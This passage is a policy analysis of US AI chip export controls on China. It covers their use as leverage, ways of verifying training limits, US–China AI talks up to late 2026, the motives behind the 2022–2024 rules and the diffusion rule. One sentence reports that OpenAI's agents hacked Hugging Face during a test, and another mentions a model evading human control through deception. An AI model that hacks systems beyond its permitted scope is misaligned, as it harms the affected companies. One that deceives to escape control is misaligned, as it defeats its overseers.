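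Neither decision limits chips, though, and an embargo doesn't have to rule out an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet Union for decades, and in the same period the two superpowers signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States also told the Soviet Union about its permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

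### Chips as something to trade

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe adapts President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards in the 1950s. O'Keefe proposes that a group of countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to prevent outsiders from undercutting them. Countries that accepted the rules would get access to the technology.

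Amodei's entente strategy includes a similar offer. He hopes that isolated adversaries will eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Triolo quotes this line and predicts that anyone who expects a superpower to accept such a bargain will be unpleasantly surprised.

The controls can work as leverage only if China badly wants the chips, and Chinese developers' complaints about shortages suggest it does. Washington must also be willing to sell the chips in return for a safety commitment, and Beijing must believe that a later president won't ban them again. That belief would be hard to justify in 2026, after four years in which the US kept changing its rules, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

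A more basic difficulty is that using the controls as leverage means giving up at least part of the lead that supporters of the lead-time argument want to preserve. The United States could limit the loss by selling only a limited number of chips, or by selling them only to data centres that inspectors can visit, but it would still give up some of its lead.

The kind of limit also affects what each side would want in return. If both countries agreed never to train a model above a certain size, China could catch up to that size, while the United States would have to stop there. The Americans would be giving up more, so they would have little reason to offer China chips in exchange for signing. If both countries instead agreed to buy no more chips, the American lead in compute would become permanent, and China would want a lot in return. Chips are therefore useful leverage mainly for the second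 kind of agreement, which China is also less likely to sign.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies less on trade. They expect the superpowers to deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might achieve it. They want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, largely to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The United States and China share that interest, so chip controls of this kind could be part of an agreement between them instead of an obstacle to one.

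### How could anyone check a limit on training?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The training limit is very strict, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 took three to five times as many operations to train.

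Inspectors would first have to convert a limit on training into a number of chips. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed during training completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |

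Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, so MIRI can exempt such small groups of chips.

#### Counting the chips

Counting starts at the factories, where inspectors record how many chips are made and give each one a serial number. Owners declare the chips they hold and report each sale, breakdown and disposal. If the factories have made more chips than the owners can account for, some are missing. Counting this way is feasible because so few factories can make advanced chips or the high-bandwidth memory they need.

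The count would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. One percent of that is 230,000, enough to complete eight training runs of 10^26 operations each in 100 days. Inspectors who lost track of one chip in a hundred could miss a very large secret project if one buyer collected all the missing chips.

#### Locating them

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Computers in several cities can narrow the area down. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying its answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

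A location check can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in Beijing, but not what the chip is doing. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it elsewhere. If a chip stops responding, inspectors can't tell whether it is broken, switched off or hidden. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building chips that stop working when they leave their approved location, but that doesn't help with the millions of chips already in use.

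#### Inspecting data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and a site that draws 40 megawatts needs a substantial connection to the electricity grid. For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman think a country could hardly keep a superintelligence project secret. But a site with 290 H100s uses no more power than a large office building, so MIRI's stricter limit would be much harder to check from outside than a limit of 10^26.

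Inside the building, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register and look at how the chips are connected. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, whereas chips that answer users' questions can work in small, separate groups. If inspectors restrict the connections between groups, the owner can still answer users' questions but would find it very hard to train a large model.

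Inspectors could also check what the chips had been used for. The developer would declare what its chips had been doing and save occasional copies of the model's weights during training. Inspectors would choose a short stretch of training at random, repeat the calculation on computers that both sides trust, and see whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. Finally, they would add up the chip time they could not account for. If the total was too small for a forbidden training run, they could be fairly confident that there hadn't been one.

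Checks like these may reveal more than the other side is entitled to know. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the country being monitored. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI out of the buildings that inspectors visit. They are optimistic about a ban on superintelligence but pessimistic about controls on AI in general, whose civilian and military uses look almost the same.

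A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after five years a developer can match the capability of a 10^26-operation run with about 4 × 10^23 operations. The limit would have to keep falling, and the number of sites to inspect would grow. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

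#### What the controls contribute

Chips can be counted because their supply is concentrated, which was already true before the controls, but the controls also help. Licence applications record who bought which chips, and the controls on tools and memory slow the growth of a separate Chinese chip industry, whose factories Beijing would have to open to inspectors under an agreement.

The controls also make chips harder to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China, more than 20 times what a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs. The owners of those chips have a strong reason to hide them. The controls also increase Chinese demand for Huawei's chips, which are outside any American register.

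The larger problem is that export controls monitor only one side. In any agreement, China would need to know what American developers, who have most of the chips, were doing. An American licensing office can't provide that information. Location checks and inspections could, but only if American companies accepted them too.

### What happened when the governments talked

#### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. American officials had said beforehand that US technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. According to the two governments' statements, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement and held no second round under President Biden.

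In November 2024, two years after the chip controls took effect, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, and China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The critics are right that the controls soured the Geneva talks, but the Lima statement shows that the controls did not rule out every agreement. The Lima agreement was easy to reach because neither country had to give up computing power or admit an inspector. The Geneva talks did not test the leverage argument, because Washington had refused to bargain with the controls.

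Washington did bargain with an export control a year later. In September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. Both governments then suspended their measures as part of a trade truce. So export controls can be bargained over, but Washington used this one to get minerals, and China showed that it had its own leverage.

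#### Washington, September 2026

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson described both the corporate race and the superpower race as barely controlled, and saw little sign of an agreement between the US and China on AI arms control (Ferguson, 2026). Three months later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also launched a regular dialogue on AI, but left their disputes over technology and Taiwan unresolved (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026).

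By then BIS had eased the rules for the H200, and the trade truce had lasted almost a year. That fits the critics' view that China cooperates more readily when Washington applies less pressure. But both governments also had a new reason to fear accidents, because OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face during a test that summer. Rendall and colleagues cite the hack as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. Fear of accidents may explain an incident channel better than any change in chip exports.

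The next American restriction did not end the dialogue either. In October, Washington ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry protested, but in the same statement it asked the United States to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

#### The week of 16–20 November 2026

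- **16 November:** BIS posts the remote access rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
- **17 November:** The Chinese foreign ministry condemns the rule, and the commerce ministry threatens countermeasures.
- **18 November:** Xi welcomes Trump at Shenzhen airport, an honour that he had never shown another foreign leader, according to CNA.
- **19 November:** The rule takes effect. Trump and Xi hold talks and promise more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account quoted by NDTV. Trump also tells other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
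- **20 November:** Back in Washington, Trump announces that he and Xi will establish "joint guardrails" for AI.

This sequence counts against the view that tighter controls make talks impossible. Washington targeted what may be China's largest source of compute, and four days later Trump announced a joint safety project. But he gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

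The week's events don't support the leverage argument. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's account of the meeting, and there is no sign that Xi offered guardrails in return for access to them. The planned talks may even have influenced the controls. According to American media reports cited by CNA, Trump put off tougher chip limits before the trip, and he told reporters that you don't want to insult China just before you get there.

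Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely, but she blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see that American officials were fighting among themselves, and it didn't know whom to talk to. This differs from the problem the critics describe, because even a government that wanted an agreement would hesitate to negotiate with officials who might lose their influence within weeks.

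#### What a few cases can show

These cases show only that controls don't always prevent talks. In each of them, trade disputes, elections or scandals changed at the same time as the chip rules. All the talks took place after October 2022, so nobody can compare them with talks about powerful AI in a world without controls. An incident channel and a promise of guardrails also require little sacrifice from either side. Critics worry mainly about agreements that would require real sacrifices, and neither government is known to have proposed one.

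The talks are also poor evidence on whether the controls make China hurry. A government can talk politely about safety while its developers cut corners. Signs of a race would be a state effort to pool compute, much more secrecy, or pressure on Chinese companies to release models before they finish testing them.

#### China's response to the remote access rule

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry said that China hoped to resolve the matter through consultation but would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). By 21 November the rule had taken effect, and China had not announced any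 countermeasures.

Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told reporters in comments carried by NDTV that officials in Beijing blame divisions within the American government for the new restrictions and see Trump as their best hope of stopping them. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly blamed US domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. State media choose their experts carefully, but if Beijing does see the rule this way, it is learning more about divisions in Washington than about the importance of AI.

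China could easily retaliate by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports expire at the end of November. The wider trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected China to use rare earths to retaliate if the new Congress pushed for tighter controls.

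## Was safety a reason for the 2022–2024 controls?

In the introductions to its chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, BIS wrote about Chinese weapons and surveillance and, in the last of them, about AI that helps non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. It did not mention there that AI systems might escape human control, or that American developers needed time to be careful. People who worried about AI safety backed the controls in those years, though often for reasons other than the lead-time argument. Some of the officials who designed the controls came from a research centre whose funder was worried about AI risk. The belief those officials are known to have brought with them was that compute would decide who leads in AI, though critics see a hidden safety agenda in their link to the centre.

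### What safety advocates said at the time

Many people supported the controls without thinking about AI safety, and people who did worry about an AI catastrophe sometimes gave other reasons. The date of a statement also matters, because by 2025 the controls had become a political fight and anyone explaining their earlier views was on one side of it.

#### Before the first rule

CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which counts catastrophes caused by AI among its main concerns. In April 2020 two CSET researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop selling China the machines for making advanced chips. China would then have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could refuse to supply them for harmful purposes. Flynn had come from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats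 to human survival, but he and Khan argued for the proposal mainly on security grounds.

BIS may have drawn on CSET's work, but it did not simply adopt Khan and Flynn's plan, which relied on China continuing to buy foreign chips. In October 2022 BIS cut off the most advanced chips as well as chipmaking tools, and so gave up some of the leverage that Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep.

#### Security, misuse and enforcement

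Two prominent advocates defended the controls before Congress in 2023, and both spoke mostly about security. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had worked in the Biden White House and was now running the research organisation RAND. In April he advised a Senate subcommittee to keep strong controls on leading AI chips and chipmaking equipment, but to license harmless uses of chips that the United States could slow remotely. In July Amodei told senators that the country had to secure its AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the models on companies' servers, to maintain the American lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. Much of his testimony was about the danger that AI would soon help people make biological weapons.

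Other researchers took the controls as given and worked on enforcing them. In October 2023, Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a study of how smugglers might get AI chips into China. IAPS grew out of a research group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members see AI as a leading threat to humanity. Also that October, Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS proposed a register of chips and random inspections. In January 2024, RAND and CNAS researchers proposed controls built into the chips.

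Someone who helps enforce a rule presumably approves of it, but this doesn't show what they hope to gain. Someone who wants to keep chips from the Chinese army would ask for the same register as someone who wants American developers to have more time.

#### Chips as a way to govern AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, is probably the most thorough safety case for controlling chips from these years. The paper, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI, argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because few companies make the chips and large amounts are hard to hide. Governments could therefore find out who is training large models, direct compute towards beneficial work, and stop reckless or malicious developers.

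The authors mention that governments were already controlling the flow of compute to rival countries. They also warn that badly designed measures could damage privacy and concentrate power. Their reasons apply as much to a reckless American developer as to a Chinese one, so a reader can accept all of them and still think the China controls are a bad use of the tool.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal of July 2024 has the same emphasis. The export controls it proposes would protect countries that regulate AI at home, so they would serve safety only if those countries do regulate it.

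#### The lead

Karnofsky's minefield essay appeared in December 2022, two months after the first rule. It explained why cautious developers need to stay ahead but didn't mention chip exports. Aschenbrenner connected the two in June 2024, when he praised the controls and called for a lead that would give developers time to work on safety.

Amodei's entente essay followed in October 2024 and presented chip controls as a way to give democracies a lasting advantage. He made the lead-time argument in early 2025, after all three rules had come into force, when he told Schneider that supporting the controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". This was his best-known statement of the safety reason, and it came about eighteen months after he had asked senators to protect the supply chain. He may have held the view all along, since people who testify to Congress choose arguments that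 senators care about. But his later interviews are only after-the-fact evidence of why Anthropic supported the early controls.

#### Silence and opposition

The two best-known public appeals about AI risk in 2023 did not mention the chip controls. In March the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter also called for governments to track large pools of computing power, but not for an American lead over China. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Amodei and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but made no recommendation to governments about chips.

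Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wanted much stricter limits on chips than BIS did, and for the opposite reason. He expected whoever built a superintelligence to lose control of it, so he did not seek an American lead. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for shutting down all large clusters and tracking every AI chip sold, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Tegmark made a similar argument against the entente strategy in October 2024, though he criticized the race for a lead more than the chip rules.

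| Date | Who | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Khan and Flynn, CSET | Security |
| April 2023 | Matheny, RAND | Security and misuse |
| July 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic | American lead, misuse |
| October 2023 | Grunewald and Aird, IAPS; Fist, CNAS | Enforcement of existing controls |
| February 2024 | Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues | Compute as a means of governing AI |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Military advantage and time for safety |
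| July 2024 | O'Keefe | Protection for countries that regulate AI |
| October 2024 | Amodei, Anthropic | Advantage for democracies |
| October 2024 | Tegmark | Opposed a race for the lead |

### What the government said

#### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change of policy at a technology summit (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had previously aimed only to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

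Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips, though this phrase sounds like the lead-time argument. He mentioned AI as one of several computing technologies, along with quantum information systems, and listed computing, biotechnology and clean energy as fields that would matter most in the coming decade. He valued computing for scientific discovery, economic growth and military strength. He also wanted to stop competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people".

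He cited the export controls on Russia as a success, saying they had forced its army to take chips from dishwashers. He concluded that, besides preventing the spread of technology, controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken it on the battlefield. He did not mention AI accidents or the care that developers take in the speech.

Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead also fits badly with the safety argument, because the lead shrinks whenever the country's developers slow down. A government that planned to use its lead to slow down would need some idea of how large a lead is enough, and Sullivan had just rejected the idea that any particular lead would do.

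#### Weapons and surveillance in the rules

In the background section of the October 2022 rule, BIS explained in some detail what it feared China would do with the chips:

- make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate;
- improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming;
- calculate the design and testing of nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles;
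- monitor and track its citizens without regard for their basic rights.

In this account, AI matters because the Chinese army and police can use it. BIS said it wanted to limit China's ability to keep developing AI for uses contrary to American security and foreign policy interests. It also quoted an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within ten years.

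The rule is likely to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, but BIS had a military reason for making it so broad. Under what BIS called "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government tries to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, so an exporter can't tell whether a chip will end up in a search engine or a missile programme. Older controls on American citizens' support for weapons programmes generally applied only if those citizens knew what they were supporting. For the most advanced chips, BIS therefore required a licence even where nobody could determine the final use.

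The introduction to the October 2023 rule has a little more about AI. BIS wrote that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted such models to surpass the American military. It also quoted the export control law's statement that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology. That provision makes keeping a lead a legitimate aim in itself, so BIS did not need to explain what the lead was for.

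A companion rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking equipment. Looking back on that rule a year later, BIS listed "advanced artificial intelligence systems", autonomous weapons and cyberweapons among the dangerous technologies that the equipment could support. This comes closer to treating powerful AI as dangerous in itself, although BIS was still thinking of what China would do with it.

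In December 2024 BIS added the worry about non-experts, in one sentence of its explanation of why high-bandwidth memory needed controls. By then developers and governments had been testing for two years whether chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons. Safety advocates and the government clearly shared this concern, which Amodei had raised with the Senate in 2023. But the sentence begins with military and intelligence uses, and most of the surrounding text is about China's plan for a "world class military" by 2049 and a chip industry that foreigners can't cut off.

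#### How much the law explains

BIS has to justify its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs it to control items that could serve threatening military programmes, spread weapons of mass destruction, or undermine American foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. An official who privately wanted more time for alignment research would still have had to justify the controls on those grounds. The absence of AI safety from the rules is therefore weaker evidence against a safety motive than it first appears.

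The omission is still evidence, for two reasons. First, when the danger from non-experts became a serious worry, BIS included it alongside weapons proliferation, and it could have presented a loss of control over Chinese AI as a national security threat in the same way. Second, Sullivan was giving a speech, which didn't have to satisfy a statute, so he could have mentioned safety without legal risk.

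#### Safety in other documents

The Biden administration did worry about loss of control. Less than two weeks after the October 2023 chip rule, Biden signed an executive order requiring AI developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. The order described several dangers, including a model that evades human control through deception. So the government could describe this risk by then, and it did so in rules for American developers. Handling the risk separately from the chip controls makes sense, because controls on China do nothing directly about a misaligned model in California.

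The National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, linked the two subjects more closely than anything before it. In it, he warned that misused AI could strengthen authoritarian governments and lead to human rights abuses, and that AI could do harm even if nobody intended it. He told the government's AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts on their own.

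Yet the memorandum was mainly a plan for using AI. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, presented it at the National Defense University and thanked the Defense Department and intelligence colleagues who had worked on it. In the memorandum, Biden warned that the country would lose ground to its competitors if the government was slow to adopt AI. The tests were supposed to make fast adoption safe. Biden did not suggest that the American lead allowed anyone to go more slowly.

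The table covers Sullivan's speech, the introduction or background section of each rule, and the memorandum.

| Text | Military use | Surveillance | Misuse by non-experts | Loss of control | Time for careful development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan's speech, September 2022 | Yes | Indirectly | No | No | No |
| Chip rule, October 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chip rule, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
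| Memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | As part of human rights abuses | Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, as something to test for | No |
| Memory and tools rule, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### What the officials said afterwards

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, gave a long account of the controls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* in late 2025. He said that he, Saif Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that compute would be decisive. Few senior officials cared about AI while they were dealing with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, but Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope". The first rule came out after about two years of work within the government, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT.

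Buchanan said that the policy did not depend on any assumption about AGI. "When we justified them, we talked about nuclear weapons, cryptologic modeling", he recalled, along with other uses that the chips had even before anyone considered really powerful AI. The 2022 texts confirm this for nuclear weapons. But he was describing how the group justified the controls, which may differ from what motivated them. In the same interview he said that research on scaling and the release of GPT-3 in 2020 had convinced him that AI would transform international affairs. It would be odd if that belief had played no part in the controls.

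A government can expect very powerful AI without wanting to develop it slowly. If it expects AI to transform war, it has good reason to want the lead for itself, and Buchanan talked about the lead this way. When Schneider warned against relying on a lead in compute, Buchanan replied that even the best defence of the policy is only that "it buys us time", and that "we get zero points" if the country doesn't use this time.

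That is very nearly the fifth premise of the lead-time argument, but Buchanan wanted the time for something else. He was worried that the army and the intelligence agencies would be too slow to adopt AI. His comparison was with the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War and Germany used far better at the start of the Second. The controls help American companies to build the best models, he argued, and the country could still lose if its rivals put AI to better military use. On this view the proper use of the lead is to deploy AI faster in the place where mistakes could be most dangerous. (Buchanan did accept that the military should move somewhat more slowly than a start-up, because lives depend on it.)

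The changes he wished for would also have made the lead larger. He wanted the government to have restricted high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment sooner, used performance density as a measure in 2022 instead of 2023, and given the enforcers more staff. He didn't list any measure that would have made American developers use the lead for safety, although he had worked on safety policy too.

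Two of his former colleagues remember similar reasons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire, who now works there, gave military, cyber and economic reasons for staying as far ahead as possible. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that if China had the chips as well as the talent and the energy, the United States would be "in a much tighter race today". The lead-time argument depends on the race being less tight, but Chhabra offered this as proof that the controls had preserved an American advantage.

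All three spoke after leaving office, and all three had reasons to stress the military case. Critics were by then attacking the controls as the work of AI "doomers", and a justification based on nuclear weapons appeals to both parties. Buchanan also disclosed that he advises Anthropic, a company that wants the controls to continue. His account deserves more trust than these interests alone would suggest, because it agrees with what Sullivan and BIS said in 2022, before the "doomer" accusations began.

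Buchanan was still in office when an interviewer asked him whether Biden's AI policy had been consistent or had changed course. He thought it was consistent and said it "was written by the same people", according to a December 2024 transcript published by The Cipher Brief. If the people who wrote the safety policy also wrote the chip policy, they can hardly have thought about the two entirely separately. This may be the best evidence from the period that safety mattered to the controls at all, but it shows only that they could have had safety in mind.

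### Did people worried about AI risk shape the policy?

#### The charge

In an October 2023 investigation, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a group called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told *Politico* that the network drew attention to imagined future catastrophes and away from harms AI was already doing, and that the rules it favoured would help the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied directing the advisers' work.

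In a second article that December, *Politico* reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. RAND defended its advice as part of its normal work for the government.

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, broadened the charge by accusing Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it and portraying Biden's AI policy as the work of effective altruists and their donors. He also pointed to Biden officials who had gone on to work with Anthropic. Amodei replied in October 2025 that his company says when it agrees with the government and proposes an alternative when it doesn't, and that it too wants to maintain America's lead in AI.

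#### What the evidence consists of

Most of this evidence is not about the chip controls. *Politico*'s first article dealt mainly with Congress and proposals to license AI models, and its second with the executive order. The White House and BIS wrote the first chip rule in 2021 and 2022, when Horizon was only starting up.

The link to Anthropic has a similar problem. Chhabra joined the company after leaving the government, and Buchanan advises it, but a job taken in 2025 can't have caused a rule issued in 2022. Their roles could suggest that they had long sympathised with the company or hoped to work there, but could equally mean that it needed some of the few people who understood both chips and national security. Anthropic was about a year old when the White House was preparing the first rule, and it had not yet released a product.

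The connection through CSET is stronger, because the work there came before the controls. Buchanan and Khan had worked at CSET before joining the White House, where Matheny, CSET's first director, also served. Buchanan confirmed that many of them had written about the subject in 2019 and 2020, and that "the theory was worked out long before". Schneider remarked that the controls had needed political appointees who brought their own expertise, and argued that a government with a good analytical staff wouldn't need a CSET to employ such people. If senior officials were paying little attention, a few well-prepared advisers may have had unusual influence over whether the rule came in 2022 or much later.

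Open Philanthropy's money very probably helped by paying for a place where future officials could study chips, but that doesn't mean the funder's fears decided what those officials wanted. Buchanan describes a 2020 paper by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic as the strongest technical signal. The paper showed that models improve predictably with more compute, which is a premise of the lead-time argument. Although this finding came from people who worried about AI safety, a military planner would also want to know it, so officials could accept it without sharing that worry.

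The controls also had other sources. The first Trump administration had restricted chip supplies to Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Schmidt chaired, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Matheny was a member, so the two groups overlapped, but the commission's case was about security and economic competition. Some kind of chip policy against China would have been likely even if Open Philanthropy had never made a grant.

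Buchanan said that Nvidia and other companies lobbied against the controls, but that the advisers understood the technology and mostly won on the facts. People tend to credit their own victories to the facts, but his account helps explain why safety is missing from the official reasons. The rule had to pass through many departments, and most officials in 2022 did not expect powerful AI soon. They would find an argument about nuclear simulations persuasive, but the idea that American companies needed time to align a superintelligence would probably have sounded like science fiction.

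Internal White House documents could show whether anyone made the safety argument. Without them, the most plausible reading is that some advisers hoped a lead would let American developers be more cautious, that military reasons were enough to get the policy adopted, and that the government never turned that hope into a plan. None of the three rules required American developers to do anything with the time a lead would give them.

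## Why was the AI diffusion rule dropped, and what replaced it?

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to the lead-time argument than any earlier US chip rule. In it, BIS wrote that spreading the most advanced AI in stages would leave time to develop safety measures before the technology reached the whole world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with friendly governments. The replacement, which took another eighteen months, restricts what Chinese companies can rent abroad more tightly than the diffusion rule would have, but it has no controls on model weights or on where companies may train frontier models.

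### How the rule was meant to work

Earlier rules required licences for China and a few dozen other countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required one for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, and then exempted most of the trade that BIS considered harmless. It divided countries into three groups:

- **Allies.** Companies based in the United States or 18 other places (Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom) could buy chips for use in any of them without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them out to outsiders for frontier training.
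- **Embargoed countries.** For China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, the presumption of denial stayed in place.
- **Everyone else.** Buyers in the remaining countries, among them Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates, could get chips up to certain limits.

BIS set the limits for this last group in TPP. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives the number of chips:

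| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gives security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Nationally approved data-centre operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

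The limit of 50,000 chips per country attracted most of the attention, but small orders and approved operators' chips did not count towards it. Several operators could win approval in the same country, each with its own allowance. Three approved operators could have had almost a million H100s in one country by 2027, if its government had reached an arrangement with Washington and the operators had met the security conditions.

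BIS set the operators' allowances to keep their clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. It had never before specified the lead it wanted in months. This lead was over countries such as India and Poland; Chinese companies were not supposed to get any of these chips.

The limits would work only if the frontier kept moving. A single buyer with a country's entire allocation of 50,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could have finished a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. A run of that size was at the frontier in January 2025, but BIS expected it to be ordinary by 2027.

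#### A company with 100,000 chips

A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could also apply for a single "universal" approval to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. BIS then limited how it could distribute its chips. Suppose an American cloud company with this approval owns 100,000 H100s:

- It has to keep at least 50 percent, or 50,000, in the United States.
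- It has to keep at least 75 percent, or 75,000, in the United States and the allied countries together.
- It can put the other 25,000 elsewhere, but no more than 7 percent of its total, or 7,000, in any one country.

The company would need at least four countries to use all 25,000. It could place 7,000 each in India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, for example, and the last 4,000 in Poland. A French company would face the 75 and 7 percent limits but not the first limit, so it could keep most of its chips in France.

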